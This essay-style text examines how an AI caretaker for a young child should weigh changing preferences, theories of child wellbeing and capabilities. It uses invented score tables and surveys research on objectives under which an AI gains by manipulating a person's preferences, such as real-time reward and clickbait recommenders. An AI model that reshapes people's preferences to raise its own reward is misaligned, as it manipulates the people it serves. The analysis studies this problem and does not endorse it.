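
| | Score from the adult who grew up on screens | Score from the adult with the varied childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Life that starts with screens | 10 | 1 |
| Life that starts with variety | 2 | 7 |

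Only one of these adults will ever exist. An AI that maximises her final approval will choose screens, which score 10, over variety, which scores 7. Each adult would endorse her own upbringing and be appalled by the other upbringing, so the fact that she approves does not favour either one. The AI's choice depends entirely on the gap between 10 and 7, which may exist only because one adult is easier to please. Harman's case of Mary gives us reason not to base the choice on that gap.

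Nothing in the table marks screens as the worse option, either. If we swapped the labels, so that the childhood scoring 10 was full of friends and music and the one scoring 7 was spent on screens, the AI's choice would look right. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the influence on Bob can seem desirable when the same mathematics comes with a different story.

### Eight ways to count the scores

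Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in this position. Most of them add up rewards over a period of H steps,

U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0 to H − 1,

and differ in which θ does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment (θ_t) | It pays to turn her into someone who gives high scores |
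| Final reward | The person at the end (θ_H) | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence pays if she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start (θ_0) | Her first preferences get locked in, or the AI pushes her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot aim at better preferences than those, and some harmful influence still pays |
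| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Influence that works at once still pays, and the AI cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct (θ\*) | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person for the worse |
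| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of whom may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

Real-time reward, under which each Mira scores the moments she lives through, can favor raising her on screens even if she enjoys a varied childhood more. Suppose she enjoys the varied childhood more by 5 points a year for eighteen years, which puts variety 90 points ahead. As an adult, she scores each year at 10 if she grew up on screens and at 7 if she didn't, so the screen upbringing gains 3 points a year and draws level after thirty years. By the sixtieth year of her adult life, it is 90 points ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the AI could ever achieve without it, then over a long enough period the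 best policy is always to bring the change about.

Planning less far ahead does not reliably help. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that looks one step ahead and always serves clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. A short-sighted caretaker would hand Mira the tablet for the same reason.

An AI that serves a person's *initial* preferences might still have a motive to change her, as Carroll and colleagues show by adapting a case of Derek Parfit's. In their version, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An AI could likewise hold an eight-year-old who dreams of being a gymnast to that plan after she has outgrown it. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because without the AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming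 of poetry. Even if the designers declare Derek's ambition to be the correct reward function, the AI will still make him miserable.

These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers is closer to maximising final reward, since raters judge the answers after reading them, and flattery can sway their judgments.

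The remaining two objectives avoid these dangers, but they can rule out everything except inaction. Under the constrained version, the AI may not alter how the person's preferences develop, which leaves only inaction in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider. ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, allows influence only if every self the person could become finds the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Toothbrushing should pass easily, but when the possible selves disagree strongly, as Bob's do, only inaction passes.

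Carroll and colleagues use toy examples and assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each would change. They point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

### Weighing one self against another

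In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes a compromise for someone whose choice would change his values. He suggests that this person think of himself as a collective of his past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of their values. Pettigrew's own example, from a blog post of the same title, was whether to adopt a child when parenthood would change what he valued.

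The compromise helps an adult because his present self can outvote a future self he would find repugnant. It helps Mira much less, because at two she has no view about the two lives. Suppose her present self has a weight of *w* and scores both lives at 5, and the adult she becomes has a weight of 1 − *w*. Screens then score 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and variety scores 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*). Screens win by 3(1 − *w*) unless the adult's weight is zero, in which case the two options tie.

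We could instead add up the scores of both possible adults, including the one who will never exist. With equal weights, screens gets 11 (10 + 1) and variety gets 9 (2 + 7). That result depends on counting a point from each adult as worth the same. If we rescale the scores so that each adult gives 1 to her favourite life and 0 to the other, the result is a tie. To break it, somebody has to say whose values deserve more weight, and Mira can't yet do so.

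### What is different about an infant

Our judgment that the AI wrongs Bob depends heavily on his objecting beforehand, but Mira has hardly any preferences for the AI to override. An initial-reward objective would have to start from the few she has, such as liking the tablet and disliking having her hair washed. Locking those in would be absurd, because everyone expects a two-year-old's wants to change and most carers try to help them change. The objective makes more sense as she gets older, but by then the AI has already influenced the preferences it would start from.

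The baseline causes more trouble. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on that comparison. If a recommender system does nothing, the user might read a book, but if an AI with sole charge of a two-year-old does nothing, she is left alone in the house. Under constrained real-time reward, the AI would have to let Mira's preferences develop as they would under neglect. It could not teach her to talk, since language would change what she is able to want.

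ParetoUD fails in the opposite way. Although it was too cautious for Bob, it is far too permissive for Mira, because almost any upbringing is better than neglect. Suppose both adults would score a neglected childhood at 0. Both upbringings in the example then pass, because even the less satisfied adult scores each of them above 0. Neither upbringing beats the other on both adults' scores, so the AI may choose either.

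Designers could use a higher baseline, such as the care Mira would get from people if the AI did not exist. Suppose the adult who grew up on screens would score that life at 3, and the adult who had the varied childhood would score it at 6. Screens now fail because the second adult scores them at 1, below her baseline of 6. Variety also fails because the first adult scores it at 2, below her baseline of 3, so the AI must leave Mira to her family.

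If Mira's family is loving and has time for her, that may be the right answer. But if the AI is there because no one else is available, there is no such baseline. Her parents also shape her wants, and their influence counts as natural only because someone has decided to use it as the baseline. If they would have put her in front of a television all day, that would count as the normal course of her development.

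This problem becomes more serious as the child depends more on the AI, because it makes less sense to compare the AI's actions with doing nothing. When a talking toy is switched off, the child's day goes on much as before, so doing nothing is a clear and harmless option. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define, and an infant's sole caretaker is close to the hardest case.

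### Would a fully informed Mira settle it?

Perhaps the AI should ignore both actual adults and ask what Mira would choose if she knew everything relevant. As an alternative to Carter's view, Van De Veer mentions one of this kind, on which an act is justified if the person *would* consent under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever hold. He adds that this view has its own problems. The best-known similar idea in AI research is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Carroll and colleagues class it as a privileged reward.

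Full information does remove some approval that rests on ignorance. The adult who grew up on screens may score her life at 10 only because she has never had a close friend and doesn't know what she is missing. If her score fell to 4 once she found out, the AI would have reason to choose variety, which still scores 7.

The hard cases are those in which she knows the facts and is still glad. Harman's young mother fully understands her situation. Telling her more would not make her wish she hadn't had her child, and that is not irrational. Each of the two adult Miras could read all of the other's diaries without changing her original score.

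A fully informed toddler may be too unlike Mira to speak for her. Another problem arises when her upbringing is itself in question. To work out what she would want after reflection, the AI has to imagine her growing up in a particular way, and it may arrive at different informed wishes if it imagines a childhood on screens than if it imagines a varied one. Substituted judgment, the legal rule of deciding as a person would have decided if able, has the same problem when the person has never been able to decide.

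Carroll and colleagues consider only selves that the person could actually become. They note that the selves we aspire to may be out of reach, and that including them would require even more value judgements. Someone would have to decide which facts to give the ideal self and which habits of thought count as improvements. If the designers decide that the ideal Mira values friendship above entertainment, the AI will give her a varied childhood, but it will be aiming at the designers' view of a good life.

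### Governing how preferences form

In response, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose "constructive alignment", in which designers govern how an AI system influences the development of preferences over time, rather than having it simply satisfy them. Under this proposal, a person's preferences should stay coherent and grounded in good information, and she should endorse them on reflection. The AI's influence should stay within limits that rule out manipulation, and it should leave her more able to act when the future is uncertain.

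This proposal fits a caretaker much better than preference satisfaction does. An AI that looks after Mira will shape her wants whether or not anyone intends it to, and under the proposal, designers would monitor that influence. Suppose that over six months Mira asks for the tablet more and more and for everything else less and less. An AI that only serves her wants will get better at supplying the tablet. Designers who follow Kanwal and Tran would treat the narrowing of her wants as a warning.

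Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. A carer who refuses a request for the sake of someone's higher purposes is giving priority to one of the deeper layers, but a two-year-old has little beyond short-term wants.

Reflective endorsement is also a weak check for Mira, who can't yet reflect on her preferences. The AI would have to rely on her later endorsement, which its care will have helped to produce. Asking her along the way is better than waiting until she is thirty, because an eight-year-old's protest can still change how she is raised. But Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, so asking her also influences what she prefers.

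In the worked example, the adult who grew up on screens could pass most of their tests. Her preferences fit together, she endorses them, and she may know the facts about her life and never have been lied to. Her upbringing is most likely to fail the condition that the AI should leave her able to act when the future is uncertain, since she may be able to do little besides watch. This objection depends on what she can do rather than what she wants, and it is related to the idea that a carer should leave a child an open future, with the important choices still hers to make.

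Kanwal and Tran observe that people have long shaped preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and schools try to make children care about fairness. Teachers justify this by the belief that fairness is worth caring about, not by a prediction that the children will approve. They would still believe it if a differently taught child grew up content without caring about fairness. A caretaker that helps form Mira's preferences needs a similar view about what is worth wanting.

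## Which goods make a childhood go well, and do they count only as preparation?

Several philosophers have listed what they think is worth having in childhood. Because these lists are objective, an AI caretaker could adopt one as its alignment target from the day Mira is born, long before she has preferences.

### Four lists

The philosopher Samantha Brennan names ten goods, which Skelton quotes in *Children's Prudential Value*. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who write about the ethics of family life, name five interests that every child has. David Wendler, who works on the ethics of medical research with children, names four. Anna Alexandrova gives just two conditions. A child fares well if she develops abilities that suit her stage of development and should equip her for a successful future where she lives, and if she engages with the world as a child does, with curiosity and spontaneity.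 In *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being*, Alexandrova and Raghavan add that any such theory must treat a child's wellbeing as mattering in itself, and not just as a stage on the way to her wellbeing as an adult.

| | Brennan | Brighouse and Swift | Wendler | Alexandrova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | health, physical activity, sport | health care, food, shelter | food, water, warmth, sleep | learning to use her body |
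| Relationships | with children and adults, physical affection | emotional connection with others | with people and animals | emotional security |
| Play and exploration | unstructured, imaginative play, time outdoors | being carefree | – | curiosity, exploration, spontaneity |
| Feelings | bodily pleasure, emotional wellbeing | enjoying childhood, managing emotions | contentment, freedom from suffering | pleasure, happiness, awe |
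| Mind | music and art | enough reflection for autonomy | – | reasoning, making decisions |
| Part in a community | helping at home and beyond | understanding and following basic morality | – | – |
| Her own wants | – | – | preferences, hopes, projects | – |

All four accounts cover the body and relationships. Three include play or something close to it. Wendler doesn't list play, but a child who never played would rarely be content. The blanks in Alexandrova's column matter little, because her second condition covers many of Brennan's goods.

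Only Wendler includes the child's own preferences among the goods of childhood, so only his list gives the AI a reason to play the video simply because Mira reaches for the tablet. Brennan thinks it is good for children to contribute at home. An AI that lays the table before Mira can carry a spoon to it deprives her of that good, however efficient it is.

Skelton doubts that anyone can establish what belongs on the list, but he thinks this may not matter much in practice, since the theories recommend many of the same pursuits. This overlap is reassuring when parents are the caretakers, because they would follow any such list loosely. But an AI that tries to score as highly as possible on one list has no reason to spend time on anything missing from it. Given Brighouse and Swift's list, such an AI might play music for Mira only when it improved her mood or taught her something.

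### When a good leaves the child cold

Suppose the AI takes Mira to a toddler music class every week. She is neither upset nor interested, and she waits by the door until it ends. On Brennan's list, the class is still good for her. Many people find it hard to believe that something can improve a child's life when she takes no interest or pleasure in it. A defender of the list can reply that pleasure is on it too, so a class Mira enjoyed would be better for her. Skelton thinks this reply concedes too little, because a child with enough of the other goods could still count as faring well without ever being happy.

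Richard Kraut defends a hybrid theory he calls developmentalism, which holds that people of any age flourish when they develop and use their mental, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers and enjoy doing so. Neither pleasure nor development is good in itself without the other. Mira benefits if she laughs as she learns to pour water from one cup into another, but the music class is good for her only if it helps her later.

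Skelton doubts that this fully answers the objection. Kraut seems to treat pleasure as a sensation, and a person can be indifferent to a sensation. If an activity can't benefit Mira when she is indifferent to it, it is unclear why adding a sensation she is also indifferent to would help. Skelton's own theory therefore requires satisfaction, which involves some approval, perhaps unspoken, of how things are. On this theory, a young child fares well when she finds satisfaction in intellectual activity, valuable relationships or play.

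In his earlier chapter, Skelton describes these three goods in enough detail for a caretaker to use. Intellectual activity includes being curious, reasoning and making art, but passively taking in facts is not enough. Relationships with adults don't have to be equal, since the adult loves and guides while the child trusts and defers. Friendships with other children count even if they are brief and the parents arrange them. Play is something a child does for its own sake, such as swinging on a swing, and Skelton cares most about the spontaneous, unstructured kind.

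The need for approval is difficult to apply to babies. A six-week-old who settles when someone picks her up may feel pleasure or relief, but it is hard to believe that she is endorsing anything. Skelton credits this doubt to Lin and, in response, suggests dividing childhood in two. For the youngest children, wellbeing may consist of pleasure in the right activities, as Kraut thinks, with satisfaction replacing pleasure as their judgement develops. Skelton admits that the original objection then applies to babies again, since a baby might be indifferent to a sensation of pleasure. He thinks the objection may matter less at that age, because a baby hardly has a point of view that a good could fail to fit.

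Hybrid theories also have a drawback. A child who feels joy at the sun on her face isn't learning, playing or enjoying anyone's company, so on a strict hybrid view her joy is not good for her in itself. Skelton softens this by distinguishing full welfare from low welfare. A sweet drink or a silly joke does make a child better off, but much less than the same amount of happiness from being with a friend. Likewise, if a girl is happy because she thinks her classmates love her, when in fact they mock her whenever she leaves the room, he thinks her happiness still counts for something, but far less than it would if they really loved her.

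Roger Crisp finds it mysterious that friendship should count for nothing without happiness but a great deal with it. One could reply that friendship counts for a little on its own, but then the hybrid theory looks very much like a list theory on which friendship and happiness together score highest. Skelton recognises this difficulty and allows that list theories may turn out to be the most promising for children. The remaining disagreement is over goods the child doesn't enjoy, which can be worth a lot on a list view but little or nothing, beyond what they lead to, on a hybrid view.

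### Do children and adults need one theory or two?

If satisfaction replaces pleasure as a baby grows, a different theory of wellbeing might apply to her once she is an adult. Lin argues against this in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). The paper extends his case for testing theories on newborns into a defence of one theory for everyone who has any wellbeing.

In *Treating Adolescents Differently*, Skelton, Black and Forsberg respond to Lin's two main reasons for applying one theory of well-being to everyone. The first is that a single theory is simpler than several. They reply that simplicity helps to choose between theories only when they fit our considered judgements equally well. The second is that it is hard to see what could make a theory true of some people and false of others. They reply that a new ability could. For example, pleasure may be good for someone regardless of what she wants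 until she can reflect on her desires, after which its value may depend on whether she wants it.

Cormier and Rossi (2020), in *Is children's wellbeing different from adults' wellbeing?*, also defend a single theory, at least for human beings. They ask when one theory would stop applying and another would start. Children grow up gradually, and no birthday could plausibly change what is good for someone in itself. If only pleasure mattered for children and only the development of higher abilities mattered for adults, a person's pleasures would stop being good for her when she became an adult. Growing up doesn't seem like something that could cause that.

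Skelton and colleagues agree that there is no abrupt change. They think wellbeing depends mostly on objective goods in early childhood and more on a person's own attitudes as she matures, with long periods in which it is unclear which account applies. Pleasure can remain important throughout. They also propose that what they call shielding, or protection from the full effect of one's own decisions, is a good that belongs mainly to one stage of life. If a sixteen-year-old refuses a blood transfusion that he needs to survive, they think it is good for him that a parent or a court can overrule him, though most adults would regard the same treatment as a grave insult.

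Part of this dispute is about what counts as a different theory. Cormier and Rossi distinguish what is good for someone from why it is good. A sandpit may be good for Mira and a chess club for her grandmother. If both are good because Mira and her grandmother enjoy using their powers, as Kraut would say, one theory covers both.

The two sides recommend much the same care for a two-year-old, but they differ about what should happen as she grows up. On a single theory, the AI can keep its target and look for new things that meet it, while on the gradual view the target has to give Mira's attitudes more weight as she matures.

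### Are children happy only in hope?

Adults often judge a childhood by what it leads to. Brennan, in *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, observes that people justify health care decisions for children by the children's future health and heavily discount the effect on them now. She adds that education policy focuses on producing competent workers. An AI whose designers judged it by Mira's later school results would have the same bias.

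Aristotle thought that a boy cannot be happy. He took happiness to be activity that expresses moral and intellectual excellence, which a boy is too young for, so people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies that this shows only that children don't fare well in the way adults do. Children may fare well in another way. And people who call a child happy usually don't have her prospects in mind. A seriously ill child who will recover fully has an excellent future, but her life is going badly now.

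David Velleman reaches the related conclusion that a cow can have good and bad moments but not a good or bad life. He holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it. A cow can care about what is happening to it, but it has no idea of itself as lasting through a series of good and bad times, so it can't care how its life is going as a whole.

Velleman thinks the order of events affects how good a life is. He compares two people who each spend ten years in a troubled marriage and are then happy. One divorces and marries someone else, while the other's marriage recovers. Even if their good and bad moments add up to the same total, he thinks the life in which the marriage recovers is better, because the struggle led to the later happiness.

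Velleman doesn't make clear where children fit, but Skelton points out that young ones seem to be in the cow's position. This would be a strange result for a caretaker, because if Mira's moments don't add up to anything good or bad for her, the AI can't justify a dull morning by saying it makes her month better on balance.

Skelton thinks Velleman's view conflicts with common sense. When we say that a child soldier had a terrible childhood, we mean more than that she had many terrible moments. Adding up moments may be a mistaken way to measure a life, but it isn't arbitrary, contrary to what Velleman claims. And something might be good for a young child because it contributes to her development, even if she can't care about it. These replies rest on intuitions about cases, but the judgement about the child soldier is much firmer than Velleman's general principle.

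Michael Slote accepts that childhoods can go well or badly but thinks they count for less than the prime of life, which we take most seriously. If we learned that a happy and successful statesman was miserable as a boy, Slote says, we would hardly revise our view that he had a fortunate life, unless the misery spoiled his adult life. Slote thinks captaining the school team or earning scout badges matters at the time but doesn't matter much to the life as a whole.

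Skelton answers with the example of the swimmer Katie Ledecky, who won an Olympic gold medal at fifteen. Her win seems to contribute as much to her life as it would have at an older age. Slote can reply that he discounts only successes typical of childhood. But close friendships with other children and time with grandparents are typical too, and it is hard to see why their timing should make them count for less. Skelton also has a better explanation of the scout badges. The value of an achievement may depend on how much choice, effort and skill went into it, and children's achievements may involve less of these.

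None of the four lists includes badges or captaincies, so Slote's best examples don't count against the lists. His statesman is a harder case because he really was miserable as a boy. Still, if he could have had a happy childhood and the same career, we would all prefer that. This shows that childhood counts toward how well a life goes, though not that it counts as much as adulthood.

### Goods that lead nowhere

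On the most extreme view, things in childhood are good only if they contribute to adulthood. Few philosophers defend this explicitly, because it implies that if a child has an illness that will kill her at six, her life goes no better if she spends her last summer playing than if she spends it staring at a wall.

Colin Macleod argues that some goods of childhood have value even when they are "developmentally inert", meaning that they make no difference to the adult the child becomes. His examples include adventure and aesthetic exploration. He thinks children realise these goods by using their abilities and facing challenges, so even a valuable childhood includes some frustration. An AI that followed Macleod could let Mira struggle with her puzzle for a while even if no later skill depended on it.

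Anca Gheaus goes further and suggests that children have privileged access to certain goods, such as experimentation and variety, that are largely out of adults' reach. Brighouse and Swift similarly think that being carefree is good in a child but a flaw in most adults. Skelton considers these claims unnecessary, because rejecting the extreme view requires only that some things are good for a child now, whether or not they are also good for adults. He would explain the value of being carefree by saying that it helps a child enjoy play or makes the enjoyment better.

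If Gheaus is right, however, a caretaker has to think about timing. Mira could learn to read at seven instead of five, but she may not be able to make up for missed pretend games at thirty.

Sarah Hannan argues that childhood is, on balance, bad for children. She says that some of its supposed special goods, namely being carefree, trusting people easily and being innocent about sex, can put a child in danger when she doesn't understand the risks. Hannan also considers four features of childhood bad in themselves. Children are poor at working out how to get what they want, and they have no settled values to guide their choices. Other people control their lives, often without explanation. They are also extremely vulnerable, because they struggle to meet even their basic needs. Hannan agrees that play and imagination are good for children, but she thinks the evils are bad enough to outweigh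 the goods.

Skelton imagines a boy absorbed in a game he and a friend have invented, in warm sunshine, with his loving parents looking on. The boy can't earn money or cook his own dinner, and adults tell him when to have a bath. Yet if his life is full of afternoons like this, it is hard to believe it is going badly. Skelton compares Hannan's evils to a badly run government because they get in the way of wellbeing and can cause suffering, but good care can largely neutralise them.

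Hannan answers that even a boy like this isn't secure, since things could easily have gone wrong and he could have done nothing about it. Skelton thinks this threatens the boy's wellbeing but doesn't reduce it. He concedes, though, that her description makes good sense for infants, who cry a lot, get nappy rash and depend on others for everything.

If Hannan were right, an AI caretaker would have some reason to hurry Mira through childhood. In *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, Tomlin (2018) imagines two people who take pills that alter their growth. Dane's pills make him a fully grown man, in body and mind, at the age of six. Erin's stop her growing up, and at fifty-five she is still a well-cared-for child. Tomlin's intuition is that both have been harmed, which suggests that the best life includes both childhood and adulthood. But he is suspicious of this thought, because it would be remarkably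 lucky if nature had given us the best possible mix.

Tomlin argues that if the same standard applies to childhood and adulthood, children are worse off than adults. If each stage has its own standard, the two can't be compared, and depriving someone of a childhood does not harm him. An AI caretaker can't skip Mira's childhood, so it mostly has to compare one possible childhood with another. But it also has to decide how much of her present to give up for her future. Without a common standard, there is no fact about how much adult benefit would outweigh an hour of play, so someone would have to choose.

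### An hour of drill or an hour of play

Suppose Mira is now five and has a free hour. The AI can drill her in letters and sounds, which bores her but will improve her reading later, or it can let her play. The scores below are invented.

| | Good for her now (list view) | Good for her now (hybrid view) | Good for her later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Free play | 5 | 5 | 3 |

On the list view, drill scores 2 now because Mira's mind is developing even though she is bored. On the hybrid view it scores 0 because she takes no satisfaction in it. Play scores 3 for later because it may also teach her things, such as how to settle a quarrel.

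Let *w* be the weight of a point now compared with a point later:

total = *w* × (good now) + (good later)

If *w* is 0, childhood matters only as preparation. If *w* is 1, a good counts the same whenever it happens, as the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held. Extending Slote's discount to everything in childhood would put *w* between 0 and 1.

| Weight of the present (*w*) | List view | Hybrid view |
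|---|---|---|
| 0 | drill wins, 6 to 3 | drill wins, 6 to 3 |
| 0.5 | drill wins, 7 to 5.5 | drill wins, 6 to 5.5 |
| 0.8 | drill wins, 7.6 to 7 | play wins, 7 to 6 |
| 1 | tie, 8 to 8 | play wins, 8 to 6 |

Drill is 3 points better for Mira later. Play is 3 points better for her now on the list view and 5 points better on the hybrid view. Play is better overall when *w* is above 3/3 = 1 on the list view, or above 3/5 = 0.6 on the hybrid view. When *w* is between 0.6 and 1, drill is better on the list view and play is better on the hybrid view.

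The later scores are the least certain. Suppose drill has only an even chance of giving Mira any lasting advantage over play. Its expected lead falls from 3 points to 1.5, and play then comes out ahead overall at any weight above 0.5 on the list view and above 0.3 on the hybrid view. A caretaker unsure about a lesson's long-term benefits should therefore be more willing to let her play, even if it cares a lot about her future.

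The table also covers only one hour. It makes more sense to score whole weeks, because the fifth hour of drill in a day teaches Mira less than the first, and a child who has had no play all week needs it more than one who has just spent the morning in the park. At a weight of 0.5, an AI that applied the same scores to every hour would always choose drill, and Mira would never play.

The AI might also make the drill more fun. If Mira came to enjoy it as much as free play, it could score 5 now on both views and would have the higher total at any weight. That is a good reason to improve her lessons, but not to replace all her play with them. Skelton values spontaneous, unstructured play, in which Mira can decide that the letters are fish and throw them in the bath. A game that an AI has designed to teach reading is not that kind of play, even if she enjoys it as much.

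### What Mira's AI should do

On a list view, the AI should look for goods that are missing from Mira's week. If she hasn't been outdoors or seen another child since Monday, it should arrange both. Her indifference to one park is a reason to try another, but fresh air is still good for her.

Mira's indifference matters much more on a hybrid view than on a list view. The AI should look for a version of the activity that she enjoys. If it can't find one, it should drop the activity unless the later benefits justify the boredom. Mira would stop going to the music class, but she would still have her teeth brushed. The AI would also need a better idea of how she feels, which is a disadvantage because a toddler's feelings are hard to read.

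When two-year-old Mira cries over her puzzle, both views favour helping her over playing the video, unless she is too upset or tired to carry on. If reasoning is on the list of things that are good for her, help can be good for her even while she is cross. On a hybrid view, the effort is good for her in itself only if she finds some satisfaction in it, so the AI might turn one piece the right way round to let her finish. Calling her grandmother in could be better still, because Mira would have both the puzzle and the company of someone she loves.

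## What would it mean to aim at a child's capabilities?

An AI can make sure that Mira plays by sitting her down with a toy, or it can make sure that she has the toys, space and company to play whenever she feels like it. The first approach aims at a functioning and the second at a capability. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum think capability is usually the right aim for adults, because it leaves people to run their own lives. It is much less clear that capability is the right aim for a two-year-old.

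### From a book to a story

Suppose a neighbour gives Mira a picture book. She can turn the pages and point at the bear by herself, and she can follow the story if her grandmother reads it aloud. In Sen's terms, the book is a resource, following a story is a functioning, and her real opportunity to follow one is a capability. A conversion factor is anything that affects how much a person can get out of a resource. Some are personal, such as Mira's hearing and vocabulary. Others are social, such as a custom of reading to children at bedtime, or environmental, such as a library on the bus route.

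Conversion factors are the differences between people that affect what they can do with the same resources. Dixon and Nussbaum (2012) point out in *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach* that two people with the same income may be able to do very different things with it, because their bodies need different things or because they start from different social positions. A deaf toddler with the same picture book as a hearing child needs someone who can sign the story.

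Children also have a conversion factor that most adults lack. Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues (2006) observe in *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities* that what a child can do with her resources depends on what her parents, guardians and teachers decide. It also depends on those adults' own capabilities, so a grandmother who never learned to read can do less with the book. An AI that aimed at Mira's capabilities would find out who is free to read with her at seven o'clock, whereas one that counted resources would order her more books.

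Nussbaum also separates a person's internal capabilities, meaning her developed skills and state of health, from her combined capabilities, which require the right circumstances as well. A six-year-old who can read but has no books has only the internal capability. Mira, at two, has the book but can't read it yet, so her carers have to read it to her while they help her develop the skill herself.

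### Ten capabilities and a minimum of each

Sen has not endorsed a fixed list of the capabilities that matter, because he thinks they should be chosen through public discussion. Nussbaum proposes ten, which she considers necessary for a life worthy of human dignity. The right-hand column below illustrates what each might mean for a two-year-old.

| Capability | What it covers, in brief | For Mira at two |
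|---|---|---|
| Life | living to a normal age | a locked medicine cupboard |
| Bodily health | good health, food, shelter | vaccinations, regular meals |
| Bodily integrity | free movement, safety from violence, sexual and reproductive choice | room to run about, nobody who hits her |
| Senses, imagination and thought | education, creative work, free expression, pleasure | stories, songs, crayons |
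| Emotions | love, grief and justified anger, without crippling fear | people she can become attached to |
| Practical reason | forming a view of the good and planning a life by it | almost nothing yet |
| Affiliation | life with other people, self-respect, equal standing | family, other toddlers |
| Other species | concern for animals, plants and nature | a cat, a patch of garden |
| Play | laughter and recreation | a sandpit, a silly game |
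| Control over one's environment | political participation, property, fair work | little beyond a few toys of her own |

Most of these capabilities have an obvious version for a toddler. Practical reason and control over one's environment barely do, and they are the two closest to what an adult means by running her own life.

Nussbaum sets a minimum level, or threshold, for each capability and does not allow a surplus of one to make up for a shortage of another. Two plans for Mira's week can illustrate this, with made-up scores for health, affiliation and play and a minimum of 4 for each. The first plan scores 10, 9 and 1, and the second scores 6, 5 and 5. An AI that maximises the total picks the first, by 20 points to 16, but one that respects the thresholds picks the second, because the first leaves Mira with almost no play.

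Sometimes no plan can keep a child above every threshold. If Mira is in hospital with an infection that rules out visitors, her health may have to come before her need for company. Dixon and Nussbaum call such a conflict tragic, because the person who falls below a threshold has still suffered an injustice, even if nobody could have chosen better, and others should look for ways to prevent a repeat. An AI that only compared totals would consider Mira's lonely week justified and wouldn't look for ways to prevent another.

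Thresholds fit awkwardly with the usual way of training AI. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward, is most easily combined with moral theories that also maximise something. He contrasts these with "satisficing", which requires only that people have enough of certain goods, and suggests that it might reduce the dangers of strong optimisation. An AI that aims only for a 4 in health has less reason to keep Mira indoors all winter to get a 10. But once every score reaches 4, it also has no reason to make her week any better. Nussbaum intended her list mainly for constitutions, to set out what a government owes each person, but most parents hope to do more for a child than justice requires.

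### What if she won't eat her peas?

A woman who fasts for religious reasons, with good food in the house, has the capability to be well nourished but chooses not to use it. On the capability approach, nobody should make her eat. If Mira throws her peas on the floor, an AI that aimed only at capability would already have done its job by putting the peas on her plate.

Sen's answer depends on the freedom a child will have later. Biggeri and colleagues quote his remark that adults' capabilities are "deeply conditional on their experience as children". A toddler who refuses a vaccine may lose a great deal of freedom later if the disease disables her, so concern for her freedom can be a reason to vaccinate her.

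But more options are not enough if Mira cannot choose well among them. *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education* (Saito, 2003) examines how education can both enlarge people's capacities and opportunities and develop their judgement about how to use them. An AI that taught Mira to operate every device in the house would do only the first.

Nussbaum allows adults to require some functionings of children. She defends compulsory schooling as necessary preparation for adult capability, and the same reasoning applies to vaccines and toothbrushing. Some philosophers generalise this, holding that justice for small children concerns what they actually do and are, and that the focus shifts gradually to capabilities as they grow up.

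The requirement still leaves room for choice. Dixon and Nussbaum want children to have as much freedom to decide as their actual or potential capacity for reasoned choice allows. They cite the legal scholar Emily Buss, who argues that young people need to practice making some of their own decisions, within safe limits. Mira can't decide whether to wear a coat in the snow, but she can pick the red one or the blue one. The AI should hold up both coats, since two-year-olds who answer aloud tend to repeat whichever option they heard last.

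Practice and protection can still conflict. Hart and Brando (2018) apply Sen's distinction between the freedom to achieve one's own wellbeing and the freedom to act on one's own goals to schools, and they point out trade-offs between the two. If the AI lets Mira pour her own milk, she gets practice and probably a wet sleeve. A spill is minor enough to accept for the sake of practice, but pouring from the kettle could scald her.

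### Play now, and robots that make time for it

If adults may require things of a child only to prepare her for adulthood, the capability approach seems to repeat the mistake of giving childhood no value of its own. Macleod (2012), in *Primary goods, capabilities, and children*, complains that philosophers have debated whether justice concerns resources or capabilities without much explicit attention to children's perspective. He has also criticised John Rawls's theory of justice for assuming that citizens have an adult's powers of agency, which leaves no place for goods that belong to childhood.

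Nussbaum can answer part of Macleod's complaint. Play is on her list, and she grounds each entitlement in a dignity that children already have, so a child is entitled to play whether or not it prepares her for anything. The complaint has more force against the argument for *required* functioning, which is based on the child's future as an adult. It also has more force against the list's failure to specify when a child should have each good, since some kinds of play may not be available later.

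Adults also can't assume that children will play without help. Nussbaum points out that in some cultures girls get so little opportunity to play that they may not know how. In the early 2010s, some ethicists writing about robots worried that children with serious impairments might also miss out on play, because feeding, lifting and medicating a child can leave a parent too tired for a game. A robot might take over some of that work, or play with the child while a human carer stayed nearby.

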